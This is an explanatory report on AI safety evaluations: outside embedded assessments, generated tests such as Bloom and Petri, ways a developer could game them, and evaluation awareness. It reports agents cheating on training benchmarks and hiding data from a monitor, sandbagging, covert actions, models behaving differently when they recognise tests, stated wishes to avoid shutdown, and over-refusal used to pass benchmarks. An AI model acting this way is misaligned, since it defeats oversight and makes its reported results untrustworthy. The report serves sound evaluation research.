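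The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. Neither project's stated aim is to check whether OpenAI trained on other organizations' evaluations. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI before, which may help it find the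 information it needs but makes it less of an outsider. It has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears to offer much more restricted access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of organizations but also concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. Such limits would matter a great deal when searching for contamination, because a company could have trained on a test's items or look-alikes at any stage, and evaluators confined to an agreed set of topics might never see the relevant data.

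## How are safety evaluations generated on demand?

To test whether a model deceives people or tells them what they want to hear, evaluators have to put it in a believable situation where it might do so. Contest problems and puzzle programs cannot supply such situations. They also depend on an answer key, but a model can mislead someone in countless ways, and often only a reader of the whole conversation can tell whether it did. Evaluators therefore have one language model write the situations and usually have another judge the results.

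### Model-written evaluations

Until 2022, evaluators mostly paid people to write test questions or relied on existing data. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, presents 154 datasets that language models generated. The simplest method was to ask a model for yes-or-no questions, and the most elaborate used several rounds of writing and filtering. Human checkers found the questions highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels.

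In tests on these datasets, larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer back to them, a habit known as *sycophancy*, and to express a desire to acquire resources. More training on human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

These datasets were still static, because the researchers generated the questions once and published them. Yes-or-no questions also mainly record a model's descriptions of itself, which may differ from its behavior in a long conversation or when it has tools.

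### Bloom, from seed to score

In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, a free tool that generates a new behavioural test each time it runs. Anthropic said in its announcement that behavioural tests take a long time to develop and can then become obsolete, partly because "the evaluations can 'contaminate' training sets for new models".

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works and applies it to four behaviours. One is delusional sycophancy, in which an AI "mirrors or validates and exacerbates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs" instead of bringing the conversation back to reality.

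A Bloom evaluation starts from a seed, which is a configuration file rather than a random number. It contains a description of the behaviour, any example conversations, the models for each stage, and settings such as conversation length. For delusional sycophancy, the researchers supplied the definition above and two real health-related examples. They set the length at five turns and did not let the tested model reason before answering.

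Bloom then runs in four stages. In the first, Understanding, a model reads the description and examples and writes a more detailed account of how the behaviour works and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account, which keeps the models on task and makes them less likely to refuse to write disturbing material.

In the second stage, Ideation, a model writes the scenarios. Each specifies the situation, the user's character, the tested model's standing instructions, and how the behaviour might appear. One scenario might involve a user who believes they can communicate telepathically with their pet.

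In the third stage, Rollout, a model plays the user. It sends an opening message and writes each later message in response to the replies, so the conversation depends partly on what the tested model says. If the scenario includes tools, such as a database, the same model makes up their output. The conversation ends when it reaches the maximum length or when the model playing the user judges that the behaviour has appeared.

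In the last stage, Judgment, a judge model reads each conversation and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. A reply that encouraged the pet owner to develop their supposed telepathic gift would score high, and one that kindly explained why telepathy is impossible would score low. The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Another model then writes a report on all the conversations.

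Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with 100 conversations for each behaviour, and repeated the whole process three times. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the users and judged the results. The elicitation rate for delusional sycophancy was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Preparing all the tests took only a few days.

Unlike a puzzle generator, Bloom usually produces different scenarios and conversations when an evaluator runs it twice with the same seed. This makes the items harder to memorize and the test harder to repeat exactly. Bloom can use fixed single messages when an evaluator needs identical conditions, but the test is then static. Bloom is a poor choice for tasks with objectively right answers, such as difficult mathematics, because the judge may not be able to tell whether the tested model's answer is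 correct.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by scoring 40 conversations themselves and comparing their scores with those of 11 models. The table shows the rank correlation for six of them:

| Judge model | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
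| gpt-oss-120b | 0.23 |

Opus 4.1's scores matched the researchers' most closely at the very high and very low ends, where agreement matters most for a test that counts conversations above a threshold. But with only 40 conversations, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.92. The comparison also favours the Claude models somewhat, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions in response to mistakes by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. The human scores came from the people who built the tool, so the correlation measures agreement with them, and other people might score these behaviours differently.

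In a second check, the researchers tested whether Bloom could tell deliberately altered models from normal ones. They instructed Claude models to behave oddly in ten ways, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects, and hid these instructions from the judge and from the model playing the user. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the normal one for nine of the ten behaviours. For the defence of objects, the elicitation rate was about 70% in the altered model and near zero in the normal one. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read those conversations, they found that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

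This was a fairly easy test because the altered models' instructions were the same descriptions that the researchers had put in Bloom's seed, so the models' behavior almost exactly matched what Bloom was testing for. A model that had learned an unwanted behavior in training might show it more subtly, or in situations the description doesn't mention.

Results varied little between runs of the same seed. But with 100 conversations, a rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points from chance alone, so small differences between models mean little. Self-preservation scores varied more than the others, partly because GPT-5, the judge in that experiment, often gave the same conversation different scores. Scenarios that reliably provoked the behaviour, or reliably failed to, gave similar scores when repeated, but those in between could provoke it in one run and not in the next.

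#### The choice of models changes the test

A stable result can still depend heavily on which models write and run the scenarios. Gupta and colleagues asked several models for 100 scenarios to test political bias. GPT-5 wrote almost entirely neutral questions, Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model, and Kimi K2 wrote significantly more with a conservative slant. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 tended to ask about policy, while Claude and Grok tended to ask for opinions.

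The results also depend on which model plays the user. The researchers had four models play the user in the same scenarios with a version of Claude instructed to become steadily more cheerful. The altered and normal models' average scores differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six with the other three. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 would have barely detected the behaviour.

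Even the ranking of the tested models can change with the evaluation's settings. In a test of whether four Claude models favoured their own work, Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly all settings, but the order of the other three shifted considerably with how much the evaluating model reasoned. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement across the four levels of reasoning was 0.38, which was not significantly better than chance.

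Elicitation rates are therefore comparable only when evaluators used the same configuration. Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to always cite the seed with their results. Replacing the scenario writer with a newer model changes the test, much as rewriting a puzzle generator does, so the evaluator would have to retest the older models.

### Petri

Anthropic had released a related tool, Petri, two months earlier. Bloom measures how often a model shows one known behaviour, while Petri looks for problems that nobody has thought to measure. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to measure how common it is.

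Petri starts from a list of short scenario descriptions. An auditor model turns each one into a conversation, playing the user and inventing the output of any tools. Unlike Bloom, Petri lets the auditor go back and try a different approach when one fails, or write part of the tested model's side of the conversation. A judge then scores the conversation for many behaviours at once.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a public list of 181 scenarios, 70 of them new. Two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each ran every scenario, producing 362 conversations per tested model. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored each conversation. Another model checked the auditors' messages for realism and requested rewrites, because a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

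People develop these scenarios by collecting ideas from real incidents and safety research, trying drafts on several models, reading the conversations and revising. Petri produces new conversations on demand, but their premises stay the same until somebody changes the list.

### The tools in 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation software. Anthropic wanted the tool to be independent of any AI company so that others would regard its results as neutral. Petri 3.0 came out with the handover, and Meridian Labs has since updated it to at least 3.0.9. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, an add-on called Dish runs the tests inside real coding products, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with those products' real instructions and tools.

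The current version of Bloom runs on Petri's software. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* lists more than 20 behaviour descriptions, from flattery to blackmail, and evaluators can add their own. For each behaviour, a model writes the scenarios in advance, along with a guide to what each range of scores means. The evaluator can edit both, and chooses separate models to write the scenarios, play the user and judge.

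Meridian Labs suggests keeping a satisfactory set of scenarios so that results can be reproduced over the long term. This makes results easier to compare, but the scenarios are static and only the conversations change.

#### How system cards use them

Anthropic says Petri has been part of its safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company also runs a larger internal audit of the same kind.

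Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives the most detailed recent account of the audit. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each model it compared, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. An earlier model, Mythos 5, and a version of it trained only to be helpful conducted the sessions. Mythos 5 also judged the results on several dozen measures. Some sessions used real software tools on isolated computers, and a few continued real sessions from inside Anthropic.

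Anthropic features the results prominently when describing its models. In July 2026, it called Claude Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date" on the audit. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 had done slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. The contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that the November system card for Mythos 5.2 also includes the audit.

Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on which scenarios are on the list. It also acknowledges several gaps, including that most sessions are in English and few involve very long tasks or several AI agents working together.

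Evaluators outside the company also use Petri. It is a major part of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

### What a developer could learn from the tools

Anyone can download Bloom and Petri, so a developer that wants to raise its model's safety scores can use them to generate thousands of conversations and train the model to respond well, without having to reconstruct the generator from published items. As with puzzle generators, this training would not break a pledge that covers only the evaluator's own items.

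#### The behaviour description

A developer can learn from the seed's description what the judge will count as bad behaviour and what it will not. In the test of self-preference, Gupta and colleagues showed a model several pieces of work, told it that one was its own, and asked it to pick the best. Choosing its own work counted as bias, whatever reason it gave. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it had more time to reason, mainly because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own work. Declining may be good judgement, but a developer could train a model to decline every such request and get a perfect score without making the model any fairer.

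An evaluator can write a private description, and should if the result matters. This gives limited protection for well-known behaviours such as delusional sycophancy, because any reasonable description will resemble the public one. It helps more when the private description covers a form of the behaviour that the public one leaves out.

#### The scenario writer's habits

A language model asked for many scenarios tends to repeat similar plots. In the self-preference test, when Claude Opus 4.1 had no examples to follow, it tended to use a format of its own. The tested model might be asked to rank three anonymous research abstracts, one describing a training method like Claude's, or three versions of a standard search program, one in Claude's coding style.

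Suppose a model that writes test scenarios has 200 plots for a behaviour and uses them equally often. By the formula for repeated puzzles, a developer that generated 1,000 scenarios with the same model would expect to see more than 99% of the plots. Every scenario in a later test might have new names, places and wording, but almost none would have a plot the developer had not seen.

Some of Bloom's variety is superficial in this way. With the original version's diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten distinct ones and four variations on each. In the current version, one standard variation changes only a small detail, such as the user's name. These variations are meant to show how stable a model's behaviour is, and they do little to prevent task contamination. Using scenario writers from several companies should help more, since their preferences differed in the political-bias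 experiment.

Petri's 181 standard scenarios are public, so a developer doesn't need to guess their plots. Anthropic's internal list is more than ten times as long and much harder for other companies to imitate, but it isn't hidden from Anthropic itself.

#### The judge's preferences

A developer that knows which model will be the judge can have it score practice conversations and train its own model on the scores. The developer's model may then learn to behave better, or just to phrase its replies in ways that this judge scores highly. Evaluators can't tell the two apart from the same judge's scores, so they need a different judge, or people, to read some of the conversations.

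The threshold creates another opportunity to improve a model's result while hardly changing its behaviour. If training lowered the score of every conversation from 7 to 6, the elicitation rate would fall from 100% to zero. Bloom can also report the average score, which would fall by only one point, so evaluators should publish both.

A judge model can also favor its own developer's models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades conversations slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, the first Claude model to do so since Opus 4.7. This did not directly affect the September audit, because Mythos 5 was the judge, but it would matter if Mythos 5.1 judged later models. Petri 2.0 uses judges from three companies, which reduces the influence of any one model's preferences but doesn't remove preferences that all three share.

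#### When the developer is also the evaluator

Anthropic created both tools, uses them to assess its own models, and publishes comparisons with competitors' models. In the original Bloom results, Claude Opus 4.1 filled every role in the evaluation and was also one of the models tested. The Claude models had the lowest rates of bad behaviour overall.

The details of those results don't suggest simple favouritism. Opus 4.1 gave itself one of the worst scores for self-preservation, 85%, and gave Kimi K2 Thinking one of the best for delusional sycophancy. Subtler advantages are harder to rule out. Claude models may handle scenarios written by Claude unusually well, and researchers who have spent months reading such conversations may train their models with the same situations in mind, without meaning to prepare them for the test.

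In part of its September system card, Anthropic says that none of the safety evaluations reported there use the same tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs as its training, except where clearly marked. This promise is broader than a typical no-train pledge because it covers the test generator as well as the test items. But it allows Anthropic to train on the same behaviours with different tools, and the company claims only that many of the evaluations cover behaviour it doesn't directly target in training. Outsiders cannot check how different the training scenarios are from the evaluation scenarios. Petri's move to Meridian Labs doesn't change this, because Anthropic still runs its internal audit with its own list of scenarios.

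## Do newly generated safety tests show that behaviour has really changed?

A developer usually wants its model to score well. High programming scores attract customers, and good results on honesty tests reassure both customers and regulators. But some safety evaluations measure dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer may prefer a low score on these, because a model that crosses a danger threshold may need costly safeguards or a later release. Anthropic, for example, treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, partly because it still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

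New items prevent only some of the ways to get the preferred score:

| What the evaluation measures | Score the developer prefers | How to get it without a real change | What new items prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful abilities | High | Train on the items or close imitations | Memorized answers |
| Good behaviour | High | Train on scenarios like the test's | Memorized responses |
| Dangerous abilities | Low | Test a model that refuses or doesn't try | Nothing |

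### Why a low score is hard to trust

Memorized items do little harm in a test of dangerous abilities, because they usually make the model look more capable than it is, and the more serious mistake is a score that is too low. A model with thorough safety training will refuse a new dangerous request just as it refused the old ones, so the evaluator learns little about what it could do for someone who got past its refusals. The score can also be too low because the evaluator gives the model too few tools or attempts, or because the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

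Testing a version with less safety training avoids most of the refusals. Anthropic did this with Opus 5.5 to measure how well it could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The altered version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Outside evaluators need the developer to supply such a version. Charnock and colleagues cite assessments by METR and the biosecurity organization SecureBio that used one.

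A generator can help detect sandbagging by supplying practice problems rather than new test items. An evaluator who is allowed to fine-tune the model can train it briefly on these problems, then test it again on others. A large rise in its score after so little practice suggests that the model already had much of the ability and had not been showing it.

### Why narrow training matters more for behaviour

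If a model has only learned to solve one generator's puzzles, customers who give it other problems will soon see it fail. Deception is harder to notice. A model that never misled the invented users in a test could occasionally mislead real ones for months before anyone found out.

A developer can unintentionally train a model to behave well only in test-like scenarios. Suppose a developer rewards a model for being honest in thousands of generated scenarios with a similar style. The model earns the same reward whether it learns to be honest everywhere or only in scenarios of that style. New scenarios from the same generator can't distinguish the two outcomes, because the model would pass in both cases. If it were honest in all of 300 new scenarios, an evaluator could be 95% confident that it is dishonest in fewer than about 1% of that generator's scenarios, but the result wouldn't show how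 often it is dishonest in other situations.

### Agents that trained models to pass safety benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how far such training carries over. They asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each run, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test items, and another model checked their code for benchmark material before each run.

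The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. A model that improved from 40% to 70%, for example, closed half the gap. The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The other eight behaviours fell in between.

The gains held on evaluations that the agents had not been optimizing for. For every behaviour, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a hidden benchmark. The hidden benchmarks for power seeking and privacy were weaker checks because each was another part of a source the agents had already used. The trained models also behaved better in almost every comparison in Petri, where an auditor model invented new scenarios.

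Chen and colleagues give more detailed Petri results for two behaviours. One is deception. The other is prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or in a tool's output. Petri scored these from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. The last column applies the same gap measure to the Petri scores:

| Behaviour | Gap closed on the optimized benchmarks, best method | Petri score before training | Petri score after training, a leading method | Gap closed in Petri |
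|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 86% |
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 | 28% |

The two kinds of score are not strictly comparable, partly because the Petri judge rated the worst moment in each conversation. Still, the training evidently did much less to stop deception in open conversation than the benchmark results suggested. Raising the benchmark score further may not have helped, since a method from the middle of the deception leaderboard scored 5.4 in Petri, about the same as the leading method. The researchers audited only four methods for each behaviour, so they leave open whether the gains levelled off.

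#### Training against a single benchmark

When the agents had only one benchmark to optimize, their gains mostly did not carry over to other benchmarks. A team working on prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on its benchmark, but its method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Each of three teams of eight agents optimized for a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. But on three other measures, the average change from each team's winning method was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

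All the test items were new to these models, so the experiment closely resembles a refreshed evaluation. It shows that shallow generalization, a gain confined to one test, occurs in safety behaviour as well as in puzzles and murder mysteries. More new items from the same benchmark would not have revealed the problem. The broader improvement in the main experiment probably depended on optimizing several benchmarks from different sources at once.

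#### Passing by refusing

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Some jailbreak methods scored very well this way, but the researchers rejected them. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

The same thing happened when 12 agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to improve on ten behaviours at once. They tested each version with 548 Petri conversations. The highest-scoring version got 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too much. The best version they accepted got 21.6. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how the model responds to ordinary requests.

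#### Agents that broke the rules

The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, a small-scale version of publishing the best of many variants. In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format and tried to hide this from the monitor. None of these imitations reached the top three on a leaderboard, but they show that a developer that leaves training to AI agents could break a pledge not to train on tests without any employee deciding to.

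#### A larger model

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a Petri-based measure of good behaviour, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions against the same audit, so even though the conversations were new each time, this is weaker evidence of a general change than the small models' results on hidden benchmarks.

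### Training against covert behaviour

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research tested larger models on a more serious problem. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles before acting. The principles prohibited covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately failing a test.

The researchers used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed greatly from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. A roughly thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tests is much better evidence of a general change than the same reduction on new scenarios from the generator used for training.

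The models in the study often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. The researchers found causal evidence that this belief made covert actions less common and that its absence made them more common, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests.

### How well do models recognize tests?

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can distort results. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

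*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, including ordinary chats and programming sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the person seemed to have a genuine need. The researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model.

They report the results as an AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did best:

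| Company | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

These figures measure what a model can recognize when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly. The real conversations in their study came from public collections, which may differ from a company's traffic.

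A model can register the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the numbers that each of six open-weight models computes internally as it reads. For every model, the classifier could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. The result doesn't prove that the models use the distinction, since the classifier may have picked up a difference in topic or format.

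### Are generated scenarios easier to recognize than real use?

The UK AI Security Institute investigated this while testing whether models would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that Petri's auditor sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake output, or played an unconvincing user. They built a more realistic version that imitated Claude Code, including its tools and how it handles long sessions.

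They then separated two things that might make a model suspect a test: the simulated environment and the task. To test the environment, they took records of their staff's work in Claude Code, had a model summarize each task, and ran the same tasks in the simulator. Three Claude models saw pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and had to pick which was the evaluation. Most did slightly worse than chance, but the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

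The sabotage scenarios used the same simulator, but all the models rated them as more test-like than real work. The task itself must have accounted for much of the difference. For example, few real users ask an AI to retrain its own replacement to be less inclined to protect itself, so a model with information about its normal use has good grounds for rating such a request as a likely test. Generated scenarios can be nearly indistinguishable from real use when the task is ordinary, but the most important safety tests rarely involve such tasks.

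Souly and colleagues argue that a test can remain valid even if the task makes the model suspicious, because the same task would also make it suspicious in real use, where it would presumably behave the same way. This argument works well for situations that will occur in much the same form. It is weaker if the real situation would contain convincing details that the simulation lacks, such as months of genuine files and messages.

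The researchers also tested GPT-5 and found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. Without being asked, the early Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12.7% of cases when it could not reason first and 17.1% when it could. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

### Why a new scenario can look familiar

A generator can change the names, company and plot of its scenarios but keep the features that make them recognizable as tests. The user may still explain the problem too neatly, the incriminating email may turn up in the first folder, or the story may lead to one obvious moral choice. A model trained on many such scenarios could learn these signs and use them to recognize a new scenario as a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

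A model's writing style also affects how much a conversation seems like real use. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, all six judging models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, mainly because of the model's style rather than the users' tasks.

This also affects a promising alternative to invented scenarios. OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the tested model write a new one. The user's messages are then real, and daily use keeps supplying new test items. But when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages, the original model's style still affected the ratings. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the judge. The method also requires access to private conversations, which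 the developer controls, and it can't cover dangerous situations that have not yet arisen.

Petri's auditor can go back and try again when the tested model says it suspects a test. This produces more conversations without such remarks, but the model may still suspect a test without saying so. Souly and colleagues therefore report remarks in the final version of a conversation separately from remarks in any version. They acknowledge that the auditor might sometimes have found a version in which the model hid its awareness, though they expect this effect to be small with current models.

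### How much could recognition change a score?

Suppose a model recognizes a share *r* of the tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at a rate *u* in the rest. The evaluator measures a rate of (1 − *r*) × *u*. If the model recognizes 80% of the tests and misbehaves in 10% of the others, the measured rate is only 2%. Writing new scenarios in the same style leaves *r* unchanged, so the evaluator would get 2% again and might take that as confirmation of the first result.

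Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that recognising a test could have a substantial effect on a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating an audit as a test and that this had influenced one of its choices. It found such signs in 43% of the audit conversations with Mythos 5.2. The earlier figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

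In the simple model above, an increase in *r* from 32% to 43% would reduce the measured rate of misbehaviour by about 16% (0.57/0.68 ≈ 0.84), even if *u* stayed the same. An improvement of that size between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2 could therefore be due entirely to better recognition. The true effect may be much smaller, because the affected choices could have been minor or made no difference to the score. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

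A developer could estimate how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by suppressing the internal signals associated with being tested and running the same scenarios again. Li and colleagues cite two studies and two Anthropic system cards in which such interventions changed safety-related behaviour. Outsiders can do the same with open-weight models, but they lack the necessary access to closed ones. Without such an estimate, it is hard to attribute a falling score on a generated test to better behaviour.

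Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### What a promise about training adds

A new test answers different questions from Anthropic's statement that its safety evaluations, except where marked, share no tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with its training:

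| Question | What a new test can establish | What the statement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on this scenario? | It did not, if the scenario is newer than the model | It did not, but outsiders have to trust the developer |
| Did it train on others from the same generator? | Nothing by itself | It did not, if training used different tools and designs |
| Did it train on the same behaviour in other scenarios? | Nothing by itself | Nothing, because such training is allowed |
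| Did the developer choose training methods by their results on the test? | Nothing by itself | Nothing |
| Does the model behave well in real use? | Only as far as the test resembles real use and the model doesn't treat it differently | Nothing |

The developer's statement is most useful for ruling out practice on the same generator, which is where a new test is weakest. But the agents that optimized a single benchmark never saw its test items, and their gains still hardly carried over beyond that benchmark, because they kept whatever raised its score. A developer that repeatedly runs a safety evaluation during development and keeps the training methods that score best can get the same result without breaking its promise.

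Training on the same behaviour is also often desirable. A developer that finds its model encouraging delusions should train it not to, and a rule against training on any related scenario would forbid this as well as cheating. The developer can instead disclose which behaviours it trained on, which evaluations guided its choices, and which evaluations it ran only at the end. Those run only at the end give the best evidence of a general change, particularly if other people wrote the generator and the developer has never had access to it.

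On-site evaluators could check such a disclosure, since Charnock and colleagues include training environments among the systems that evaluators might examine. The evaluators could compare the training scenarios with the test scenarios and find out how often the developer had consulted each evaluation. They would still need realistic tests to learn how the model behaves when it sees no sign that it is being tested.
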